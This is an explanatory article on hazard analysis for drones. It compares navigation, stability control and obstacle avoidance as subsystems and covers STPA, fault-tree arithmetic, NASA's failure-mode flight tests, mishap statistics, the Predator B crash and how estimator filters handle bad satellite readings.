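# Hazard analysis of drones: navigation, stability control and obstacle avoidance as separate subsystems

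## How a drone is controlled and what a hazard analysis looks for

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm, preferably before it is built. A drone could fall on somebody, fly into a wall or lose its parcel. The causes are harder to list than the harms, because several layers of software lie between the destination an operator enters and the speed of a propeller. Analysts therefore usually split the control system into subsystems. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) lists the customary three as navigation, stability control and obstacle avoidance. Navigation works out where the drone is and where it should go next, stability control keeps it upright and in the air, and obstacle avoidance keeps it from hitting things.

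Splitting a drone into subsystems makes the analysis manageable, because nobody can think through every state of the whole drone, but a specialist can analyze an altimeter or test a motor on a bench. Someone then has to combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches a newer method of hazard analysis, accept this approach only where studying the parts separately does not distort the property of interest. Whether a drone meets that condition depends on how its parts connect.

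### From waypoint to propeller

Most small civil drones are multirotors, which fly on several propellers (usually four) with blades at a fixed angle. They have no rudder or flaps, so the autopilot can control them only by changing how fast each motor turns. To move sideways, a multirotor has to tilt so that part of its thrust pushes it in that direction. Autopilots manage this with a cascade, a chain of control loops in which each loop's output becomes the next loop's target. PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots, both work this way.

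Suppose a delivery drone is hovering with its nose to the north, and the route planner sets a waypoint 5 metres ahead. The position loop subtracts the drone's estimated position from the waypoint and multiplies the difference by a constant, the gain. The gains in this example are round numbers for illustration. With a gain of 1 per second, an error of 5 metres becomes a commanded velocity of 5 metres per second. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows an outer position loop that is nearly as simple, with an added limit on the velocity.

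The velocity loop compares those 5 metres per second with the drone's actual velocity, which is still zero, and outputs an acceleration. It is a PID controller, meaning that it adds up three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated so far (the integral) and one to the rate at which the error is changing (the derivative). For an error $e$ the output is

$$k_P\,e + k_I \sum e\,\Delta t + k_D\,\frac{\Delta e}{\Delta t}$$

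where the three $k$'s are gains that the designer tunes and $\Delta t$ is the time between updates. Suppose the sum comes to 2 metres per second squared. The autopilot now needs a lean angle, and for small angles the conversion is simple: the angle in radians equals the acceleration divided by gravity, so 2/9.81, or just under 12 degrees. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, reconstructed these steps from the source code of ArduPilot's multirotor version and describe a correction for height as well. A tilted drone has less of its thrust pointing up, so the software divides the throttle by the cosine of the tilt. At 12 degrees that adds about 2 per cent.

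The attitude loop compares the 12 degrees with the drone's current attitude (its roll, pitch and yaw) and outputs a rotation rate. The rate loop compares that rate with the gyroscope's reading and outputs a torque. The mixer then converts one total thrust and three torques into a command for each motor, using a matrix that encodes where the motors sit on the frame. The rear motors speed up and the front ones slow down, so the nose dips and the drone starts moving north. As the drone nears the waypoint, the position error shrinks, which lowers the commanded velocity, and the same control chain tilts the drone backwards to brake.

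What the autopilot gives up when the motors reach their limits affects safety. PX4 allots vertical thrust first, which leaves at most $\sqrt{T_{max}^2 - T_z^2}$ for horizontal thrust, where $T_{max}$ is the maximum thrust and $T_z$ the vertical part. If holding height takes 80 per cent of the maximum, up to 60 per cent is available horizontally; if it takes 95 per cent, about 31 per cent is. An overloaded drone therefore brakes and swerves less sharply than an empty one, even when every part is working. ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control* describes a mixer that likewise favours one axis over another when the combined demands exceed what the frame can deliver.

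### Where the estimator and obstacle avoidance come in

Every subtraction in that chain needs a measured value, and no single sensor supplies position, velocity and attitude together. That is the job of the state estimator, usually an extended Kalman filter. The filter repeats two steps. It predicts the drone's present state from the accelerometer and gyroscope, and it corrects the prediction whenever another sensor reports:

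$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{measurement} - \text{expected measurement})$$

The factor $K$ sets how much weight the filter gives the sensor relative to its own prediction. *ROScopter* (Moore, Reid and colleagues, 2026) describes a research autopilot in which one such filter feeds every other module. The filter takes heading from a magnetometer, height from a barometer and horizontal position from satellite navigation. It discards satellite altitude because the altitude readings of ordinary receivers can drift a long way. It also uses satellite velocity, which corrects the attitude estimate through the filter's equations. In this design, errors from the satellite receiver, a navigation sensor, can therefore reach the loop that keeps the drone level.

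Obstacle avoidance can act at different points in the control chain. PX4's *Collision Prevention* works while a pilot is steering by stick in one particular flight mode. It records the obstacle distance in each of 72 sectors around the drone. If the pilot's command would bring the drone too close to an obstacle, it restricts the velocity and alters the acceleration before that becomes a tilt. ArduPilot's *Object Avoidance with Bendy Ruler* covers autonomous flight and acts earlier in the chain, changing the drone's path. It probes many directions around the drone and picks an open one that still leads towards the destination. A variant, ArduPilot's *Object Avoidance using Dijkstra’s with BendyRuler*, first plans the shortest path around known fences and switches to the probing method when a sensor detects an obstacle. In each case, the altered command still has to pass through stability control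 before the drone moves.

The table assigns each piece to a subsystem. The loop rates are for ArduPilot and come from Konapalli and colleagues, and the obstacle rate comes from PX4's early tests.

| Piece | Output | Updates per second | Subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning and flight-mode logic | next waypoint | 10–50 | navigation |
| Position loop | velocity | 10–50 | navigation |
| Velocity loop | acceleration, hence tilt and thrust | 50–100 | navigation |
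| Attitude loop | rotation rate | 400–800 | stability control |
| Rate loop | torque | 400–800 | stability control |
| Mixer | motor commands | 400–490 | stability control |
| Obstacle sensing | distances by direction | about 10 | obstacle avoidance |
| State estimator | position, velocity, attitude | 100–400 | shared |

Inner loops have to run faster than outer loops. *Design of a Trajectory Tracking Controller for a Nanoquadcopter* (2016) explains that an inner loop should ideally settle before the outer loop changes its target, because otherwise the two lose synchronization. On the Crazyflie 2.0, the very small quadcopter in that work, the rate loop ran at 500 updates per second and the attitude loop at 250. Obstacle data arrive far less often. At 4 metres per second, the speed in PX4's tests, a drone travels 40 centimetres between obstacle messages and 1 centimetre between updates of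 a 400-hertz rate loop.

Engineers draw the line between navigation and stability control in different places. ROScopter's "navigation stack" includes everything down to the module that outputs a tilt and a thrust, whereas PX4 counts the position and velocity loops among its controllers. Engineers also use "navigation" to mean only position-finding, as in "guidance, navigation and control", a phrase PX4 uses to describe its flight software. The tilt command is a good boundary for a hazard analysis because an error above it sends an upright drone to the wrong place, while an error below it may mean the drone is no longer upright. The state estimator fits on neither side, and all three subsystems depend on it.

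### Losses, hazards and commands

Safety analysts give several everyday words a narrow meaning. The definitions below are Leveson and Thomas's, and the example is a quadrotor delivering a package in a forest, which Senczyszyn and colleagues analyse.

A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable. For the delivery drone, the losses are death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. One of the drone's hazards is flying closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation of 25 centimetres. This is usually harmless, but it leads to a loss if a gust comes at the wrong moment. Analysts distinguish hazards from losses because designers have some control over the distance but not over the gust. The definition of a hazard excludes motor failure, which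 is a possible cause of a hazard. It also excludes "drone in flight", which can end in a loss but which nobody building drones wants to prevent.

A control action is a command that a controller gives to whatever it controls. It becomes an unsafe control action when, in a particular context, it leads to a hazard. For example, a command to descend is safe over the delivery point but dangerous over a tree. The process model is the controller's representation of the thing it controls, including, for example, its altitude. In a drone, most of the process model comes from the state estimator, but Leveson and Thomas add in a footnote that PID gains are also part of it, since they encode assumptions about how the controlled thing responds. Gains tuned on an empty drone therefore make the process model wrong when the drone carries a heavy parcel. A loss scenario describes what caused an unsafe command,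 or why a safe one did not have its proper effect.

### The four steps of STPA

Traditional hazard analysis mainly uses two methods. Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists each part, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure.

Both methods look mainly for failures, but some accidents happen without one. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded, their sensors produced false touchdown signals. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method they teach in their handbook, looks for such cases by examining commands and feedback as well as failures.

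Its first step is to define the losses and hazards. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the drone must stay at least 25 centimetres from obstacles". In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers with commands running down and feedback running up. The cascade of a multirotor is already close to such a diagram. Drawing it can immediately reveal problems, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component with nothing to resolve the conflict. Navigation and obstacle avoidance are an obvious pair to check for this.

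The third step takes each control action and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the descend command that navigation gives at the delivery point, they might come out like this:

1. Not giving the command leads to a hazard: the battery is almost flat and navigation leaves the drone hovering.
2. Giving it leads to a hazard: navigation commands a descent over a tree.
3. Navigation gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order: the descent begins while the drone is still sliding sideways towards the clearing.
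4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long: the descent continues below the height for releasing the package, with a person underneath.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. A command of the wrong size or in the wrong direction counts as the second type. Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the four into seven for convenience in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, a study of electric vertical take-off aircraft. Each entry has to state the real situation, not the controller's estimate of it. For example, "Navigation commands a descent over a tree" is a proper entry, but "Navigation commands a descent because its position estimate is wrong" is not, because it includes a cause.

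In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes by writing two kinds of loss scenario. In one kind, the controller issues an unsafe command. For example, a drop in air pressure during the flight could make the barometer overstate the drone's height by 2 metres. The process model would then be wrong, and navigation would continue the descent for too long. A list of failed parts could easily leave out the barometer, because it has not broken. A fault in the flight computer, a flawed algorithm or an unsafe instruction from another controller could produce the same command.

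In the other kind, the drone fails to carry out a safe command properly. For example, navigation commands the drone to stop descending at the right height, but a chipped propeller produces too little lift and the drone keeps sinking. The command might also reach the motors late, or a downdraught might be too strong for them to counter. Even a thorough check of navigation's decisions would not reveal these problems.

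Scenarios of both kinds lead to requirements, such as a downward rangefinder to check the barometer over the last few metres. Senczyszyn and colleagues count writing these requirements as a fifth step. Analyses tend to produce a lot of them. Elizebeth and colleagues identified 317 unsafe control actions and worked out causes for only the 110 they rated most pressing, which still produced 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. They had to devise the rating themselves because STPA alone does not estimate how likely or severe a scenario is.

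## Dividing the drone: fault trees, failure tables and functional breakdowns

Analysts can divide a drone by its components, functions or control loops, and the choice determines where a fault appears in the analysis. Suppose the wire that powers the satellite receiver works loose. This is a wiring fault in a list of components and a loss of position in a list of functions. In a diagram of control loops, it is a missing input to the state estimator, and the analyst can trace its effects to the position loop and, in some autopilots, to the attitude estimate.

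Analysts can list a drone's functions before the design is complete enough to list its components. In a functional hazard assessment, they write down what the aircraft has to do, suppose that each function fails or works incorrectly, and rate how bad the result would be. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) does this for search-and-rescue drones. One row of the paper's table covers power management, where a drone that reports its remaining charge wrongly could run out of power unexpectedly and crash. An assessment this early can still change the hardware. In *Battery-Electric Powertrain System Design for the HorizonUAM Multirotor Air Taxi Concept* (2023), the first round of safety analysis led the designers to add two pusher propellers at the rear.

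### Is the three-way split a standard?

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the three-way split to traditional analyses such as fault trees, event trees (which work forwards from a mishap to its possible outcomes) and hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HAZOP as a method in which a team treats the system as connected nodes and uses guide words to prompt discussion of what could deviate from the intended behaviour. None of these methods prescribes a fixed way to divide a drone into subsystems. Senczyszyn and colleagues cite only a 2012 book by Leveson for this attribution, and earlier in the same paper they divide a traditional control system into perception, path planning and motor control instead.

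Most published analyses do not divide the drone into navigation, stability control and obstacle avoidance. The nearest match is the generic fault tree in *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022), which has nine branches: communication, navigation, computer, environment detection, propulsion, energy, obstacle avoidance, security and landing. It has no branch for stability control, so an analyst would have to look for the causes of a drone tipping over in the propulsion, navigation or computer branches. Giacomossi and colleagues combine navigation and stability in a single function, "Flight & Navigation", which fails when the drone loses track of its position or attitude.

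Other analysts do not divide the control system. *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory* (2017) sorts failures into lost communication, bad sensors and propulsion trouble. Project Altiscope's *Using Fault Trees to Compute UAV Mission Risk* divides loss of control into hardware, weather, maintenance and "flyaway", in which the drone wanders off. *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations* (2023) classifies by outcome: an unplanned descent, a loss of control, a working aircraft flying into the ground or an obstacle, or a part falling off. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) concentrates on transitions, such as a person switching flight modes or an automatic failsafe taking over. *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015) treats the whole drone as a black box that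 can fail in two ways, with power or without it.

The three-way split is therefore a convenient summary, not a standard. It suits a study of controllers because it covers three things a drone's software has to do throughout a flight. But it has no obvious place for batteries, radio links or people, so an analyst who uses it has to account for those separately.

### How a fault tree adds up

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, called the top event, and branches down from it through logic gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the gate's inputs occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The branches end at basic events, such as a motor seizing, for which the analyst has or assumes a probability.

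Take "loss of the drone" as the top event, with an OR gate and the three subsystems below it. In this invented example, failures of navigation cause a loss $2\times10^{-4}$ times per flight hour, failures of stability control $1\times10^{-4}$ times and failures of obstacle avoidance $5\times10^{-5}$ times. For rates this small, the chance of a loss in one hour is very nearly the sum:

$$2\times10^{-4} + 1\times10^{-4} + 5\times10^{-5} = 3.5\times10^{-4}$$

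That is one loss in about 2,900 hours. Adding the rates counts an hour twice if two subsystems fail in it, but here the error is only about one part in 10,000. In *Fault Tree Analysis applied to an Autonomous Drone System*, Mailland (2025) also teaches engineering students to estimate the top event with a linear approximation. A designer can also use the sum to decide where to spend money. Halving the navigation rate would prevent as many losses as eliminating stability failures, and twice as many as eliminating obstacle-avoidance failures.

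Analysts also use the tree without any numbers to find its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure. The method works for software as well as hardware. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* reports 11 failures, each reduced to the smallest set of conditions that guarantees it.

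Fault trees most easily go wrong at AND gates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone has two height sensors and navigation fails only if both fail. Each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is $10^{-3}\times10^{-3}=10^{-6}$, which is negligible beside the other risks in the tree.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a shared power lead. Each sensor then has a chance of $10^{-4}$ of failing together with its partner and $9\times10^{-4}$ of failing alone. The chance of losing both becomes

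$$10^{-4} + (9\times10^{-4})^2 \approx 1.01\times10^{-4}$$

This is about a hundred times the first answer and would account for half of navigation's loss rate in the example above. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so a third sensor on the same power lead would hardly help.

The same arithmetic applies to a real design. Giacomossi and colleagues want an uncontrolled crash to happen less than once in $10^7$ flight hours. They give the drone two independent flight-control channels, each failing about once in $10^4$ hours, and square that rate to get $10^{-8}$, which is within the target. But if a tenth of the failures had a shared cause, the rate would be about $10^{-5}$, a hundred times the target. The design would meet the target only if fewer than one failure in a thousand affected both channels. They also plan a separate safety monitor that must catch more than 99.91 per cent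 of flight-critical faults, but the design is still on paper.

Graydon, Neogi and McCormick (2024), in *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process*, list three procedures used alongside fault trees in the usual safety assessment of a civil aircraft to find shared causes of failure. Zonal analysis covers problems between parts that sit close together, particular risks analysis covers outside events such as a bird strike, and common mode analysis covers faults that supposedly independent parts share, such as a software bug.

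Project Altiscope's fault tree shows how easy it is to miss one. Its flyaway branch has a voting gate, which triggers when any two of four events occur: a compass error, a lost radio link, a loss of satellite positioning, or a home point that the drone cannot reach against the wind. This is sensible, because a pilot can still control a drone without satellite positioning, and a drone without a radio link can still fly itself home. The project had no reliable failure rates for the parts, so it assumed values and calculated how much each event contributes to the top event, on a scale from 0 to 1. Damage from an impact scored 0.21 and each of four weather events 0.14, while the compass, link and satellite events scored less than 0.0001.

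Yet the project's introduction describes a radio transmitter that cuts a drone's link and disrupts its compass at the same time, so the drone flies in the wrong direction when it tries to return home. One cause therefore produces two of the four events. The tree lists interference with the compass and interference with satellite reception as separate basic events. If the calculation treats them as independent, that assumption makes flyaways look rarer than they are and partly accounts for the tiny scores.

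Analysing subsystems separately and adding the results is valid only under some demanding assumptions:

- Every important cause lies inside one of the subsystems, or has a branch of its own.
- The subsystems fail independently, or the analyst has entered their shared causes explicitly.
- The effect of a failure is the same whatever the drone is doing at the time.
- No loss occurs while every subsystem is working as specified. The Mars Polar Lander violated this assumption, and STPA is designed to catch such cases.

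Flight tests and accident reports give some idea of how often drones meet them.

### NASA's failure table and flight tests

Failure modes and effects analysis starts with single parts and works up to the whole aircraft, the opposite direction from a fault tree. *Failure Mode Effects Analysis and Flight Testing for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab and Logan, 2017) describes an analysis that NASA carried out for drones that might deliver goods or inspect infrastructure beyond the pilot's sight. The imagined aircraft weighed about 11 kilograms, cost $20,000 to $40,000 and could carry a couple of kilograms for up to 16 kilometres.

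NASA divided this drone into 15 parts. The right-hand column below, which is not NASA's, shows where each part would go under the three-way split.

| Part | Function | Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | holds everything together | all three |
| Battery | powers everything | all three |
| Motors | provide lift and control | stability control |
| Autopilot | combines sensor data, manages the flight path, commands the controls | navigation and stability control |
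| GPS | gives position | navigation |
| Gyros | measure rotation rate | stability control |
| Accelerometers | help measure attitude | stability control |
| Wires | connect the electronics | all three |
| Connectors | connect the electronics | all three |
| Camera | surveillance | none, unless it also detects obstacles |
| ADS-B (a radio system for broadcasting aircraft positions) | awareness of air traffic | obstacle avoidance |
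| Payload | provides the business case | none |
| Telemetry | communicates with the ground | none |
| Speed controllers | control the motors | stability control |
| Servos | move control surfaces on a winged drone | stability control |

Only seven of the 15 entries fit neatly into one subsystem. The autopilot, which runs most of the navigation and stability software, has a single row, so a list like this is much more useful for finding a bad connector than a bad control law. The compass, barometer and ground station have no rows of their own.

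A group of specialists, in fields from aerodynamics to communications, identified how each part could fail. They rated likelihood from A, extremely unlikely, through remote (B), occasional (C) and reasonably possible (D) to E, almost inevitable. For everything above A they also rated the effect:

| Rating | Effect |
|---|---|
| I | none that matters |
| II | very minor: no damage or injury, only maintenance |
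| III | minor: low damage, light injuries |
| IV | critical: loss of a primary function, severe damage or injury, at most one death |
| V | catastrophic: the drone stops working, possibly several deaths |

These ratings are verbal, so nobody can add them up as in a fault tree. Glaab and Logan print the scales but not the ratings the group gave to each part, so readers can't check most of the table. They do explain how NASA used the results. Failures were sorted by how serious their effects were and how certain the group was about those effects. Minor, well-understood failures needed no more work. Serious failures with predictable effects became design problems for later research. Serious failures with uncertain effects, such as a motor failing on a multirotor, went to flight test.

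The testers used two multirotors with six motors each. One had three arms with a motor above and below each arm, and the other was a conventional hexacopter about a metre across. Both ran ArduPilot. A switch on the pilot's transmitter replaced the autopilot's signal to one motor with a fixed value. Turning that motor off imitated a broken motor or propeller. Holding it at a constant speed imitated a speed controller that keeps repeating its last valid command. The testers introduced these faults in hover and on a route of waypoints, increasing the severity in steps.

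Both drones hovered without much difficulty when the faulty motor was stuck at its normal hovering speed. When it was turned off, they pitched and rolled sharply but regained a stable hover. A motor stuck at 1.5 times its hovering setting or more was worse than one turned off, because the autopilot could not recover the hover. On the route, the hexacopter with one rotor off kept flying roughly straight, but it could not turn the corner and had to abandon the mission.

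Glaab and Logan rated the loss of one rotor as effect II in hover, where the drone could land on the spot, but as effect V for navigation, which was much higher than they had expected. The same fault can therefore be a maintenance job or a catastrophe, depending on what the drone is doing. The fault also crossed subsystems, because the motor belongs to stability control, but the drone stayed upright and could no longer navigate.

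The effect of a motor failure also depends on the drone's software. Glaab and Logan note that quadcopters, unlike these drones, had lost control in earlier flights when a rotor failed. In Project Altiscope's tree, one dead motor on a quadcopter can likewise lead to a loss of control. *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) later demonstrated a controller that kept a quadcopter hovering outdoors after one, two or three rotors had failed. The drone spun at almost four turns a second with one rotor gone, and it held its position less well as more failed. A row for "motor" therefore needs to specify which control software the drone runs.

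NASA also tested a winged aircraft, a former army target drone. With one aileron jammed in its neutral position, its flight looked normal. As the jam approached full deflection, the aircraft could still fly straight but gradually lost the ability to turn. Elevator jams were more dangerous, and the aircraft could not tolerate an elevator stuck more than a quarter of the way down.

The most surprising result came when the testers cut power to the aircraft's GPS unit. They expected the autopilot to carry on for a while by dead reckoning, using its inertial sensors, but the aircraft pitched over and began to descend almost immediately. They then discovered that the external compass drew its power from the same supply, so one cut had removed two sensors. This is the kind of shared cause that turns $10^{-6}$ into $10^{-4}$, and a row-by-row table of parts is poorly suited to finding it. On a drone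 with that wiring and no other compass, a single power fault would also trigger Project Altiscope's two-out-of-four gate.

Glaab and Logan concluded that drones flying out of sight must have redundant GPS units, which would protect against a broken receiver. But they thought a unit was unlikely to lose power and more likely to lose the satellite solution, from causes including solar flares, on-board interference and reflected signals. These would often affect two receivers on the same drone at once. Their other recommendation, better dead reckoning, addresses this problem more directly because inertial sensors do not need satellites.

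### What the mishap records contain

Real mishaps offer another test of how to divide a drone. Belcastro, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Hazards Identification and Analysis for Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, gathered 100 mishaps involving civilian drones of up to 25 kilograms. Thirty-five of the aircraft were multirotors and 33 had fixed wings. Four of the mishaps caused serious injury or death, two of them fatally. The primary causes were as follows:

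| Primary cause | Mishaps |
|---|---|
| Flight controls | 15 |
| Flight crew | 14 |
| Propulsion | 9 |
| Lost link | 8 |
| Software | 6 |
| Sensors | 2 |
| Remote control | 2 |
| Wind shear | 2 |
| Other | 10 |
| Undetermined | 32 |

Crew, lost link and remote control together account for 24 mishaps, more than a third of the 68 with an identified cause. None of these causes fits naturally under navigation, stability control or obstacle avoidance. Navigation is not among the primary causes, but in a second analysis, which reconstructs the chain of events before each mishap, a failed or impaired navigation system appears in six. Nineteen drones hit an obstacle, but the analysis has no category for a failure to avoid one. Obstacles appear only as an outside threat or as the thing the drone hit.

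Belcastro and colleagues count 38 cases of loss of control. Their definition also covers an aircraft that strays too far from its path and does not respond predictably to correction, so not all 38 are necessarily failures of stability control.

The records are also thin. The combination of onboard fault, outside condition and abnormal motion that ranked worst was "None / Unknown" for all three. Few reports mentioned the weather, so the small number of wind-related mishaps may be misleading. A third of the flights were for research and development, so the sample is not typical of drone use. A count of mishaps also cannot give the rates a fault tree needs without the number of hours flown. The data are good evidence that a list of onboard subsystems is incomplete, but they do not reliably show how much each subsystem contributes.

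### The Predator B crash

The crash of a much larger drone is a clear example of a boundary drawn too narrowly. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B, with a wingspan of 20 metres and a weight of up to 4.5 tonnes, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found no fault in the engine. The fuel valve had closed on a command from the ground station.

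The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the pilot's console, pushing the lever forward opened the fuel valve and moving it to the middle closed the valve. On the camera operator's console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle.

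When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to a second console. The checklist told him to match the levers first, but he was in a hurry and did not consult it. According to recorded data in the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), control passed to the second console at 03:32:57. A second later, the lever was in the stop position, and at 03:33:01 an engine warning appeared on a display. The system used the same sound for every warning, and a technician who heard it thought it meant a lost satellite link. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why.

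The crew then switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would follow its lost-link procedure, which should have made it automatically climb to 15,000 feet and circle until contact resumed. Without engine power, it could not climb. It had also begun to save battery power by shutting down equipment, including the satellite link and the transponder that reported its position to air traffic control. The automatic engine restart did not work without the satellite system. One lever position had made the second console, the lost-link procedure, the satellite link and the automatic restart ineffective, although each could have helped in some emergencies.

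Even the two consoles were less independent than they looked. The log listed 16 freezes across both consoles since the previous December. Before the flight, a technician had cleared the latest problem by swapping the main processor cards between them. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) warns that this could move an unresolved fault to the backup console. It also describes a similar event in 2004, when the engine of a related aircraft flown for the Coast Guard stopped after a change of operating position, although the crew restarted it. Customs and Border Protection told investigators that it had not used a system safety process to assess the risks of its operation.

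The NTSB's probable causes included the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room. A better-trained pilot might well have prevented the crash. But an analysis of the aircraft alone could not have found anything wrong with the camera lever, because the lever was not on the aircraft and usually controlled nothing that mattered for flight. NASA's later list of 15 parts would probably have missed it too, because it has no row for the ground station and gives the payload only a commercial function.

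Hayhurst, Maddalon and colleagues (2006), in *Unmanned Aircraft Hazards and Their Implications for Regulation*, used the accident to argue for a wider boundary for the analysis. They count the control station, radio links, payload and any launch equipment as part of the design, and they also examine the crew and how it operates the aircraft. They treat a brief loss of the radio link as an expected event, not a failure, so the lost-link procedure is part of normal flight and needs the same scrutiny as the autopilot. In the Predator's case, analysts would have had to consider what happens if the link goes down after the engine has stopped.

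## Navigation: wrong position, wrong altitude, wrong route

A drone with a navigation fault often flies steadily, but to the wrong place. The operator may not notice, because the map shows the same estimated position that the autopilot steers by. If the estimate is 5 metres too far east, the drone flies 5 metres west of its route while the map shows it on course.

The navigation subsystem steers the drone along its route and can also command it to hold position, land or return home. Any of these commands may be unsafe because the state estimator has accepted a wrong sensor reading or rejected a correct one. They can also be unsafe when the estimate is right but the stored route, geofence or home point is wrong.

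### The sensors

| Sensor | What it supplies | Common sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | position, velocity | blocked, reflected, jammed or false signals |
| Accelerometers and gyroscopes | acceleration, rotation | small constant offsets, vibration |
| Magnetometer (compass) | heading | steel, electric currents |
| Barometer | height, from air pressure | weather, temperature, propeller wash |
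| Downward camera and rangefinder | speed over the ground, height above it | featureless surfaces, trees |

A satellite receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. Before using the result, PX4 usually requires at least six satellites, an estimated horizontal error below 3 metres and an estimated speed error below 0.5 metres per second, all sustained for 10 seconds. An ordinary receiver achieves about 14 satellites and an error of 0.8 metres. But the receiver itself reports these figures, and a convincing false signal can produce excellent ones. PX4 also cannot detect faulty satellite data at start-up, when it has no earlier position for comparison, so the operator has to notice that the drone is in the wrong place on the map.

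A downward camera measures how fast the ground moves across the image. Converting that into metres per second requires the drone's height, so PX4 ignores the camera unless the rangefinder has a valid reading. If the rangefinder fails, the drone can therefore lose its speed measurement too.

### Prediction, correction and rejection

ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, written for a predecessor of the current filter, breaks the Kalman filter's prediction into steps. The filter adds up the gyroscope readings to get the drone's attitude. It uses that attitude to convert the accelerometer readings into north, east and down components, and corrects them for gravity. It then adds up the accelerations to get velocity, and the velocities to get position. Each prediction also increases the filter's estimate of its own error.

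Engineers call the difference between a satellite reading and the prediction the innovation. In one horizontal direction, the share of it that the filter adds to its estimate is

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction and $R$ that of the reading. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the satellite position one of 0.8 metres. Then $K = 1/1.64$, or about 0.61, and a reading 3 metres from the prediction moves the estimate by 1.8 metres. The filter also uses the reading to adjust velocity, attitude and the gyroscopes' offsets, so a bad position can do damage well beyond position.

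Before making any correction, the filter tests whether the reading is plausible:

$$r = \frac{|\text{innovation}|}{N\sqrt{P+R}}$$

The gate, $N$, is the number of standard deviations the filter allows. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the filter uses readings with a test ratio below 1 and rejects those above 1, and good sensors typically stay below 0.3. With a gate of 3, the limit in this example is 3.8 metres, so the filter uses a reading 3 metres off (a ratio of 0.78) and ignores one 10 metres off (a ratio of 2.6).

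Tightening the gate makes the filter reject more good readings, and loosening it lets in more bad ones. In PX4's example of a rejected good reading, strong vibration corrupts the accelerometer data and makes the predicted height wrong. The barometer is still right, but its reading is so far from the prediction that the filter rejects it. Navigation may then command a climb or descent when the drone is already at the correct height. PX4's first recommendation is to mount the autopilot on something that absorbs the vibration. Doubling the gate also helps, but it makes the filter more likely to accept a wrong barometer reading.

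### Why the filter cannot ignore satellites for long

A filter that rejected every suspicious satellite reading would have to rely on the drone's inertial sensors, whose errors build up quickly. A constant, uncorrected acceleration error $a$ produces a position error of $\frac{1}{2}at^2$ after $t$ seconds. At 0.05 metres per second squared, about half a per cent of gravity, the position error reaches 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

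A small tilt error can be worse. If the estimated attitude is one degree off, the filter subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction. The remainder, $g\sin 1^\circ$ or 0.17 metres per second squared, looks like sideways acceleration. After 10 seconds the position is wrong by about 8.6 metres, and after a minute by about 308. A gyroscope with a constant offset $\omega$ makes the tilt error itself grow, and the position error then grows with the cube of time:

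$$\tfrac{1}{6}\,g\,\omega\,t^3$$

A gyroscope offset of 0.1 degrees per second causes a position error of less than 3 metres after 10 seconds but more than 600 metres after a minute. *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a US Air Force Academy course reading, therefore treats gyroscope errors as more dangerous than accelerometer errors.

This error makes a hovering drone actually move, because the position loop keeps correcting for drift that exists only in the estimate. In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is a position-hold command that lasts too long after the position has become unreliable. The usual safeguard is to stop holding position early. INAV, another open-source autopilot, allows about 1.5 seconds of inertial position before declaring it invalid, according to its documentation, *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*.

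Drift also weakens the rejection test. Suppose the filter keeps rejecting the reading 10 metres away while the standard deviation of its own estimate grows from 1 metre to 5. The limit rises from 3.8 metres to about 15, so the reading passes even though it is no more accurate than before. $K$ is now 0.98, so the estimate moves almost the whole 10 metres.

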